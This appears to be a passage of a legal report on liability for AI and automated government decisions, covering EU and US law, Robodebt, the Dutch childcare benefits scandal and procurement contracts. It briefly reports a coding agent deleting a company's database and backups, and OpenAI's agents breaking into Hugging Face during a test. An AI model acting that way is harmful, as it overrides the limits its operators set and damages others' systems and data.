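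Suppose the supplier is solvent and pays Elias the full €90,000. Normally it could recover €18,000 from the model provider and €27,000 from the scanning company, and would bear only its own share of €45,000. If a valid clause caps the provider's liability at €5,000, the supplier bears €58,000. If the supplier has indemnified the provider completely, it bears €63,000, and the provider pays nothing for the defect in its model.

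Joint and several liability gives providers a financial reason to care who builds on their models. This is true even if their contracts are very favourable to them, because an indemnity is worth little when the customer is insolvent.

The directive makes one exception to protect small software companies. If the manufacturer of a finished product agreed in advance not to seek recourse from a small company for a defective software component, that agreement holds. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. Germany said it did so because ordinary contract law already allowed such agreements. If so, large model providers may also be able to obtain these agreements, though German courts can strike down unfair standard terms between businesses.

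### How the directive treats a false benefit debt

Suppose new software at Maria's benefits office wrongly calculates that she was overpaid €6,000. The office demands the money, and she pays. The directive treats her possible losses very differently from one another.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The €6,000 she repaid | No, it is purely financial |
| Interest on a loan she took out to repay it | No, for the same reason |
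| Unequal treatment, if the software made the error more often for foreigners | No, discrimination alone is not enough |
| Misuse of her personal data | No, data protection law deals with it |
| A car that bailiffs seize | Probably not, since nobody damaged or destroyed it |
| Medically recognised depression | Yes, including therapy and lost wages |

If the demand for €6,000 makes Maria ill, she could claim the wages she lost through illness, but not the €6,000 itself. Even that claim would be difficult, because she would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The supplier would argue that a wrong sum in a benefits calculation has nothing to do with safety.

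The directive covers only harm to individuals, although their heirs, their insurers and organisations acting for them can bring the claim. The benefits office could not use it to recover the cost of correcting thousands of debts, and businesses cannot use it to recover their own losses either. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude that deleted a company's entire database and its backups. In the EU, the company would have no claim under the directive, which does not cover data used for professional purposes.

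The usual reason for excluding purely financial losses is that they can spread without limit. A defective machine injures the people near it, but a wrong figure can cost a person money, then their landlord, then the landlord's bank. Lawmakers also tend to leave financial risks to contracts, and discrimination and privacy to separate laws. This reasoning is less convincing for benefits software. Maria has no contract with the supplier, and the people the software can wrongly charge are all listed in the agency's database, so a rule limited to them would not lead to endless claims.

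Data protection law is probably a better route for Maria. It requires personal data to be accurate and allows compensation for financial loss and distress. It also has its own form of joint and several liability between the organisation in charge of the data and a company that processes data for it. But the supplier is liable only if it broke the specific duties of a processor or ignored the agency's instructions, so a supplier that followed a bad instruction may owe her nothing.

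### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that product liability leaves out. It would have made it easier to bring negligence claims under national law, against deployers as well as suppliers, for any kind of loss that law recognises. It would not have introduced liability without fault.

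Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems before a lawsuit began. They could also have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output. If Maria showed that the supplier had skipped a legally required test, and that this had probably influenced the software, a court could have presumed that the missing test led to the wrong figure. She would still have had to prove that the figure caused her loss.

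The benefit would have varied by country. French law fairly generally allows claims for purely financial loss, but German law usually requires something more, such as the breach of a statute meant to protect people like Maria.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president were openly divided over reviving it. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

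Kokalari's argument is weak where victims are concerned, because the AI Act gives them no compensation and many of its duties do not apply yet. But van Sparrentak's comparison also misses the main gap. The new product liability rules will cover a house fire caused by an AI system, but they leave out false debts, losses to businesses and, in many cases, accidents before a product is on the market.

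The last of these has become more urgent since OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a test. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, describes similar concerns among several members of the European Parliament. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the existing rules are sufficient.

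### When a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider of a system, which in a case like Maria's is the supplier. Article 25 moves those duties to a deployer, distributor or other company that does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

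An agency that uses an ordinary chatbot to decide who qualifies for housing benefit would probably have to meet the provider's duties on testing, documentation and risk management. Few agencies could do this for a chatbot they didn't build.

The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate and share the necessary information. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore ban high-risk uses in its terms, sell to public agencies anyway and leave an agency that breaks the ban without the information it needs. The ban is fair if the provider enforces it, but much less fair if its sales staff promote the product for benefits work.

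Article 25 sets out who has to follow the AI Act, not who pays compensation. Under a similar rule in the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The new manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change.

### Suing suppliers in the United States

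American product liability is mostly state law, and it too usually excludes purely financial losses. Many states have also abolished or limited joint and several liability, so a victim there could well end up with €45,000 in a case like Elias's.

*Mobley v. Workday* offers a route to supplier liability other than product liability. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sued Workday, the supplier, instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed with the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, as Blycha and colleagues note. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly handed over the traditional hiring task of rejecting applicants, which they would not do by using a spreadsheet. In May 2025 she let his age discrimination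 claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling established that Workday had discriminated.

The agency theory covers discrimination, which the EU directive excludes, and it depends on what the software does rather than what the contract calls it. A supplier whose software in effect refuses benefits closely resembles Workday. However, the Workday ruling relied on employment statutes that apply to an employer's agents, so a benefits claimant would need a similar law. The Michigan claimants relied on the Constitution instead, and the court let them sue the contractors as if they were part of the state.

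The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in Congress in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could cover a false debt, which the EU directive would not. It would also restrict contract terms that shield developers.

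In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed a young user's mental health. Kumar and colleagues discuss the case as a possible model for AI. However, both companies offered their platforms directly to the public, so the jury did not have to divide responsibility between a model provider and a deployer.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by testing very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled people about its safety. OpenAI both built the models and ran the tests, so this case will not settle how to divide blame along a chain either. It could settle whether a model provider owes a duty to outsiders before any customer has its product. The EU directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because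 Hugging Face is a company and its attackers came from a test, not from a product on sale.

### Who should bear the cost

One view is that the model provider should be liable. The provider trained the model, sees failures across many customers and can fix an error once for all of them. It also usually has the most money. But it may not know how customers use the model, and the same mistake can be harmless in a story and disastrous in a medical summary. A provider facing unlimited liability might also refuse to serve hospitals and benefits offices, which would be a loss if the model made fewer mistakes than overworked staff.

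Making the deployer alone liable is simpler because the victim knows whom to sue. The deployer also chose the system, knows what it is for and benefits from it. It can bargain with its suppliers for protection, though this is doubtful when the provider offers standard terms that few customers can change. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent could discourage organisations from using agents at all if there are no practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

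A third view comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose an error in benefits software costs claimants €200,000 a year. The agency could prevent it by giving caseworkers more time, for €400,000 a year. The model provider could retrain its model for €1.5 million, and the supplier could rewrite its instructions and test them for €20,000. Only the supplier can prevent the error for less than it costs claimants in a year, so on this view the supplier should be liable.

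But if 100 suppliers have the same problem with the same model, their fixes cost €2 million in total, and retraining the model becomes the cheaper option. The right answer can therefore change as more suppliers use a model, even though nobody's conduct has changed.

The main weakness of Calabresi's approach is that a court has to estimate these costs, and a victim cannot know them before suing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that India consider an American doctrine that makes every company in the chain of distribution liable to the consumer, because AI companies' roles overlap too much to fit neatly into India's categories of manufacturer, seller and service provider. If this doctrine were combined with Calabresi's test, the victim could claim full compensation from any company in the chain, and the cost of prevention would matter only when the companies sought recourse from each other. The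 companies are much better placed to argue about that cost than Maria or Elias.

The combination works only if recourse reaches the company that can fix the error most cheaply. When an error is widespread, that company is often the model provider, which is also the most likely to have capped its liability in its standard terms.

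## Liability of public agencies and their claims against suppliers

Since product liability law does little for people with a false benefit debt, most of them have to seek compensation from the agency that demanded the money. A company that sells a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful. A state, however, may be immune, or liable only if its officials acted in bad faith or violated someone's rights, and the officials themselves rarely pay anything.

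### Why a state is harder to sue than a company

Traditionally, nobody could sue a state without its consent. Most democracies now allow many kinds of claims, with exceptions. The US federal government accepted liability for its employees' negligence in 1946 but kept its immunity for decisions that involve policy discretion, which might well include a decision to automate benefit checks.

Even without immunity, a wrong decision is often not enough to win damages. Courts may also require a breach of a constitutional right, as in Michigan, or proof that an official knowingly broke the law. Dutch civil courts generally treat a decision as lawful if nobody appealed in time or if the appeal failed. This rule was a serious problem for parents in the childcare benefits scandal, because the highest court for benefit disputes had upheld the tax office's demands for years.

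The usual justification for immunity is that officials who fear lawsuits will avoid difficult decisions, and that courts should not set policy by awarding damages. These are good reasons to protect a caseworker who makes an honest mistake, but much weaker reasons to deny compensation to the person who lost their benefits, since the state can pay without charging the caseworker.

### Why Dutch prosecutors did not charge the tax office

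The Dutch state is also immune from criminal prosecution. In May 2020 two junior finance ministers reported their own tax office to prosecutors. They suspected discrimination and a crime similar to extortion, in which an official demands money knowing that it is not owed. In January 2021 prosecutors declined to investigate and explained why in a letter, Openbaar Ministerie's *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021).

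The extortion allegation failed because prosecutors saw no sign that officials knew the demands were wrong. Until October 2019 the courts accepted that a family could lose its whole allowance over a small mistake, so officials were applying the law as judges then interpreted it.

Prosecutors also considered whether officials had abused their authority by stopping payments to whole groups of parents. A court had ruled in 2017 that the tax office's method did not fit the law, which provided for suspending payments. But its software could only stop payments, not suspend them. Staff seem to have believed that stopping them was allowed, and the software's limitation became part of their defence.

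The Openbaar Ministerie accepted that searching for everyone of one nationality amounted to an indirect distinction by race. It did not consider this a crime, because nationality affected only whom the tax office checked and not how staff judged their claims. This reasoning is the least convincing part of the decision, because being singled out for a check was a serious disadvantage when a family could lose everything over a missing receipt. After searching for Bulgarians, the tax office wrote to 246 of the 363 people it had found and stopped 77 benefits as a result.

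The letter added that immunity would probably have blocked a prosecution anyway. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the state could not stand trial for polluting the soil of a military airbase with kerosene, because ministers answer to parliament for what the state does. Later rulings extended this immunity to officials who carry out a public task in what they believe is the general interest, but they lose it if they act for their own gain. A bill to end the state's immunity failed in the Senate in 2015.

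The appeal court in The Hague ruled in July 2022 on victims' challenge to the refusal to prosecute. In *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, van Rij and de Vries (2022) told parliament that the court found a reasonable suspicion that the tax office had discriminated while using its fraud blacklist between 2013 and 2019, but held that the office was immune. According to Taxence, a Dutch tax news site, the court thought the tax office had violated basic principles of the rule of law but did not consider this enough to depart from settled case law. Immunity therefore decided much of the discrimination case but mattered less for the extortion allegation, for which the court also found too little evidence.

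A separate complaint on behalf of 87 victims named six current and former ministers, including Mark Rutte. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021) explains that, under the constitution, ministers stand trial for offences in office only before the Supreme Court. Only the government or the House of Representatives can order such a trial. Politicians therefore decide whether to prosecute ministers, and in this case the 2024 inquiry later blamed both the government and the House for the scandal.

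### What Robodebt victims had to prove

Robodebt victims sued the Australian government for money in a class action that began in November 2019. They eventually relied on three legal grounds.

| Ground | What the victims had to prove | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust enrichment | The government took their money without a legal basis | The money it took |
| Negligence | The government owed them a duty of care and breached it | Financial loss and distress |
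| Misfeasance in public office | An official acted unlawfully, knew this or did not care, and knew of or recklessly ignored the likely harm | Wider losses, possibly with extra damages for outrageous conduct |

Unjust enrichment is the easiest claim to prove because it does not depend on anyone's fault, but it only gives people their own money back. Misfeasance is the hardest because victims must prove what an official was thinking.

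At first the victims claimed unjust enrichment and negligence. They later alleged that the government had known the scheme was unlawful, but they had little evidence and settled for about A$112 million, which a judge approved in June 2021. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two victims, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the approval of the settlement so that they could add a claim of misfeasance. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, before the appeal was heard.

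Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the settlement in June 2026. The judge thought the main dispute at a trial would have been over what individual officials knew. Holding the government responsible for those officials would, in the judge's view, have been "smooth sailing", because they had acted in the course of their jobs and for the government's benefit. The judge also considered the case much stronger from 2017, when the scheme's problems were widely known.

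The second settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement's total. The new documents probably account for most of the difference, which makes Robodebt unusually good evidence of how much records are worth to victims. But getting those documents took a royal commission, which few victims of a smaller failure can expect.

The misfeasance claim concerned the conduct of five senior officials, but none of them was a defendant. The case settled, so no court decided whether any of them had committed misfeasance. The anti-corruption findings against two officials do not require them to pay the victims.

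### What the victims received

Suppose Leah paid her false debt of A$5,850. The government refunded that money after the scheme collapsed. She then received a share of the first settlement. The A$112 million comes to less than A$300 each if divided equally among the roughly 381,000 people who had paid. She can also take a fixed A$1,750 from the second settlement without proving any loss. If she had paid nothing towards the debt, the fixed sum would be A$1,000, and she would have to show that the demand had harmed her.

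Instead of a fixed payment, a victim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for some other non-financial harm. Close relatives and partners of people who died can also claim if a false debt contributed to the death and the loss made them mentally ill. Gordon Legal, the law firm that represented the victims and now administers the settlement, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a false debt in July 2015 could therefore wait 13 years for an individually assessed payment.

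Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive anything from the second settlement, a requirement the first settlement did not have. About 125,000 registered, according to SBS, fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. One person objected that vulnerable people would probably not realise they had to register. The objection seems fair, even though registration makes it easier to assess individual losses.

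The company that helped finance the appeal receives A$35 million of the A$475 million. That was evidently less than it wanted, as Caulfield (2026) reported in August in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. The government pays up to A$73.5 million more for legal costs and running the scheme.

In September 2026 Australia's parliament passed a law to exempt the robodebt compensation payments from tax and income tests (AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*; OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). Without the law, the state could have taken back part of the compensation by cutting victims' benefits. Services Australia still asks recipients to report changes in their bank balances.

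The Dutch scheme pays each person far more. Every parent the state recognises as a victim gets at least €30,000, and the average is €40,400, according to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents could apply until the end of 2023, and the state had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Many had waited a long time, and in February 2024 one victim said she had barely started on the financial redress after more than four years (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*).

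After the assessments, nearly 14,000 parents objected to a rejection, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch Senate. The government aimed to decide these objections by the end of 2026. Parents with larger losses can also claim additional damages. In March 2026 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, the junior finance minister, reduced the number of ways to claim them to two to simplify the process.

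About 60 per cent of recognised victims in the Dutch scheme received exactly the €30,000 minimum. A flat payment spares parents from proving losses from ten years ago with papers they may no longer have, but it can exceed the actual harm. By July 2026 the State Secretary for Finance was answering questions from parliament about press reports of overcompensation. Some overpayment is probably reasonable if it gets victims paid sooner, but the scheme has been expensive without being very fast.

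### Who paid

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by | Australian government | Dutch government |
| Cost | A$112 million, then up to A$548.5 million, plus refunds | €11.3 billion budgeted; no more than €11.6 billion expected |
| Typical payment | A$1,000 or A$1,750, or more after an individual assessment | €30,000 or more |
| Still open in late 2026 | Most payments from the second settlement | Claims for additional damages and some objections |
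| Known contribution from officials or suppliers | None | None |

SBS puts the cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements, which total about A$660 million. If the figure was calculated this way, it overstates the loss to taxpayers, because the government had no right to the A$1.763 billion. The settlements alone are a better measure, although they leave out the cost of running and investigating the scheme.

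In the Netherlands, direct compensation to parents had reached about €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, or 15 per cent of the total budget. The rest has to cover costs such as additional damages, parents' debts, payments to their children and administration. Preventing the scandal would have saved far more than the sums parents received.

No outside company chose the unlawful method in either case, so the governments had no obvious supplier to claim against. Michigan had suppliers, but taxpayers paid $20 million while two contractors paid $180,000, less than 1 per cent of the combined total.

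### Two EU rulings that reach the supplier of a score

European data protection law offers a way to hold companies further up the supply chain responsible. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. Suppliers used to argue that they only provided information and their customers made the decision.

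The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's customer, here the bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing.

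The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't rule out access in every case that involves trade secrets.

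Suppose Maria's benefits office buys a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the risk of undeclared income. Last year 500 applicants scored above 80, and caseworkers refused 490 of them. The office relies heavily on the score, so under the SCHUFA reasoning, calculating it is probably already a decision, which would be unlawful unless an exception applied. If caseworkers had approved 200 of the 500 after looking at the applicants' files, the supplier could argue much more convincingly that people made the decisions. The SCHUFA ruling was about contracts, but a benefit refusal affects people at least as seriously as a refused loan.

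Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Maria could ask why she scored 86. A useful answer would be that the software had counted her sister's loans as income and that she would have scored 45 without them. She could then show that the transfers were loans. The company could keep its formula from her if a court or authority agreed, but it couldn't use its ownership of the software as a reason to give no explanation. Officials in Telangana cited their supplier's ownership when they refused to release its source code.

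Whom an affected person can ask for an explanation depends on the supplier's role. SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, so it had to explain its own scores. A company that calculates scores only on the agency's instructions normally does not have to explain them, so the agency must. The agency can do so only if its contract entitles it to the necessary information.

The SCHUFA ruling probably doesn't apply to the provider of a general-purpose model, because the provider doesn't itself score Maria. The ruling might not have stopped the Dutch risk model either, since a high score led to a check, not directly to a refusal. Neither ruling awards compensation, although a breach of the GDPR can support a separate claim for it.

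### Paying the victim first and claiming from the supplier later

One way to protect people like Maria is to make the agency responsible to her for the whole loss, whichever company caused it, and let the agency recover the money afterwards. It could work like this:

1. Maria shows that the decision was wrong and that it cost her money. She does not have to prove bad faith or find out which company made the error.
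2. The agency pays her in full by a fixed deadline and looks for other people with the same problem.
3. The agency notifies the supplier, and both preserve their records.
4. The agency claims the supplier's share under their contract. The supplier can then claim from the model provider.

This differs from joint and several liability for companies because Maria always claims from the public body that refused her, which she can already identify and which is unlikely to go bankrupt. Under a similar arrangement in Germany's constitution, the state is generally liable if an official breaches a duty to someone, and it can recover the money from the official only if the official acted with intent or gross negligence.

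To recover its money from a supplier, a public agency has to investigate what its contractors did, which also helps establish what caused the incident. The agency can do this without delaying compensation to victims.

The contract largely determines how much the agency recovers. Suppose an error in the software costs 1,000 applicants €3,000 each, and the agency pays them €3 million. An arbitrator decides that the supplier was 60 per cent at fault, which would make its share €1.8 million. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of €400,000, taxpayers bear €2.6 million instead of €1.2 million.

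### The contract terms an agency needs

| Term | What it would do in Maria's case | Existing rule that comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | The supplier must warn the agency when another customer finds the error with family loans | Japan's procurement guideline covers incident reports by contractors |
| Log access | The agency can obtain the instructions and model version behind the summary | EU model clauses for buying AI |
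| Audit | An independent expert can test the software | EU model clauses; a US memo requires terms on testing and monitoring |
| Cooperation | The supplier must help to explain the refusal and to replay it | EU model clauses on explaining decisions |
| No blanket waiver | The supplier can't exclude or cap its liability for harm to the public | No close match; US federal rules only void some promises to protect the vendor |

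These terms also have to bind companies further up the supply chain. The agency usually has no contract with the model provider, so the supplier must obtain the same rights from the provider and pass them on to the agency. Public law seldom makes up for the missing contract. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, duties mostly fall on those who use or buy AI, and none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A contract may therefore be the only way for an agency in Brazil or Australia to impose a duty on an American model provider.

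An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies buying AI to address issues such as data rights, dependence on one vendor and continued monitoring of performance. It does not cover compensation for the public, and it does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of Medicaid.

Older federal contract rules partly limit an agency's ability to recover losses from its suppliers. They protect taxpayers by voiding terms that would make an agency cover a vendor's losses without limit. But the standard clause for commercial products has long excused the seller from indirect losses after the government accepts the product, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. A seller could argue that compensation paid to wronged claimants is an indirect loss.

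The US government can use contracts to make AI vendors pay when it considers an issue important enough. Under a July 2025 executive order on political bias, contracts for language models must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the order's neutrality principles. A similar term could make vendors share the cost when their software wrongly denies someone benefits.

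The EU's model clauses, updated in March 2025, are much closer to what Maria's agency would need. They cover logs, audits and the supplier's help in explaining decisions. But they are voluntary and leave liability to the main contract, so an agency could adopt all of them and still agree to a low cap on the supplier's liability.

The United Kingdom's Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, requires many public buyers to publish a notice if a supplier's breach leads to damages, a settlement or the end of a contract. The rule makes it harder to settle a failure quietly, but it does not require the agency to make a claim.

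### Objections to making the agency pay first

Holding the agency liable would leave taxpayers paying for a company's mistakes, but they already paid nearly everything in the cases above, usually after years of litigation, and the alternative is often that the wrongly refused person bears the loss. A stronger objection is that an agency has little reason to be careful if the national treasury pays. Charging the agency's own budget would give its managers more incentive, but it could reduce services for the people it is supposed to help. Requiring the agency's head to explain each large payment to parliament might work better.

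Suppliers may also refuse the terms. A town council has little influence over a company that sells the same product to thousands of customers, and replacing a benefits system can take years. Governments could respond by buying jointly or by making minimum terms compulsory by law, so that no supplier gains by refusing them. Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the risk, which is partly desirable because prices would then reflect the harm the software can cause. Small suppliers might struggle to get insurance, so capping their liability could be sensible if the state bears the rest. Large buyers have less excuse for accepting weak terms because they can put pressure on suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for insisting on its own terms.

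The most serious objection is that agencies may never claim against their suppliers. A lawsuit would expose the agency's own mistakes, and the agency may still depend on the supplier to run the system. Indiana sued IBM only after ending their contract. In the Deloitte case, the Australian department got back only the last instalment of the fee.

A legislature could let a body other than the agency, such as the finance ministry or a public auditor, decide whether to bring a claim against the supplier. It could also allow an ombudsman to take over the claim if the agency did nothing for a year. These measures look promising but are mostly untested for AI contracts. Without something like them, the victim would still get paid, but the supplier would have little financial reason to fix its software.

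### Australia's promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended in 2023 that Australia create a legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language where they use automation, give people a clear way to challenge the results and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also wanted a body to monitor and audit such systems. *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, by Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, confirmed in 2026 that the government had accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

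More than three years after the commission reported, the general framework does not exist. The government held consultations in 2024 and early 2025. In July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services, including aged care and disability support, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own rules. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

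A narrower duty starts sooner, on 10 December 2026, when amendments to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they use. The privacy regulator was preparing guidance on this in June, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. Leah could have learned from such a policy that the department used software to calculate debts, but not necessarily that the software had averaged her income.

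Chaney's bill would go further, but a right of review would not be enough to prevent another Robodebt, because successful appeals did not stop the income averaging. The commission's proposed monitoring body could help more if parliament gave it the power to suspend a faulty rule for everyone.
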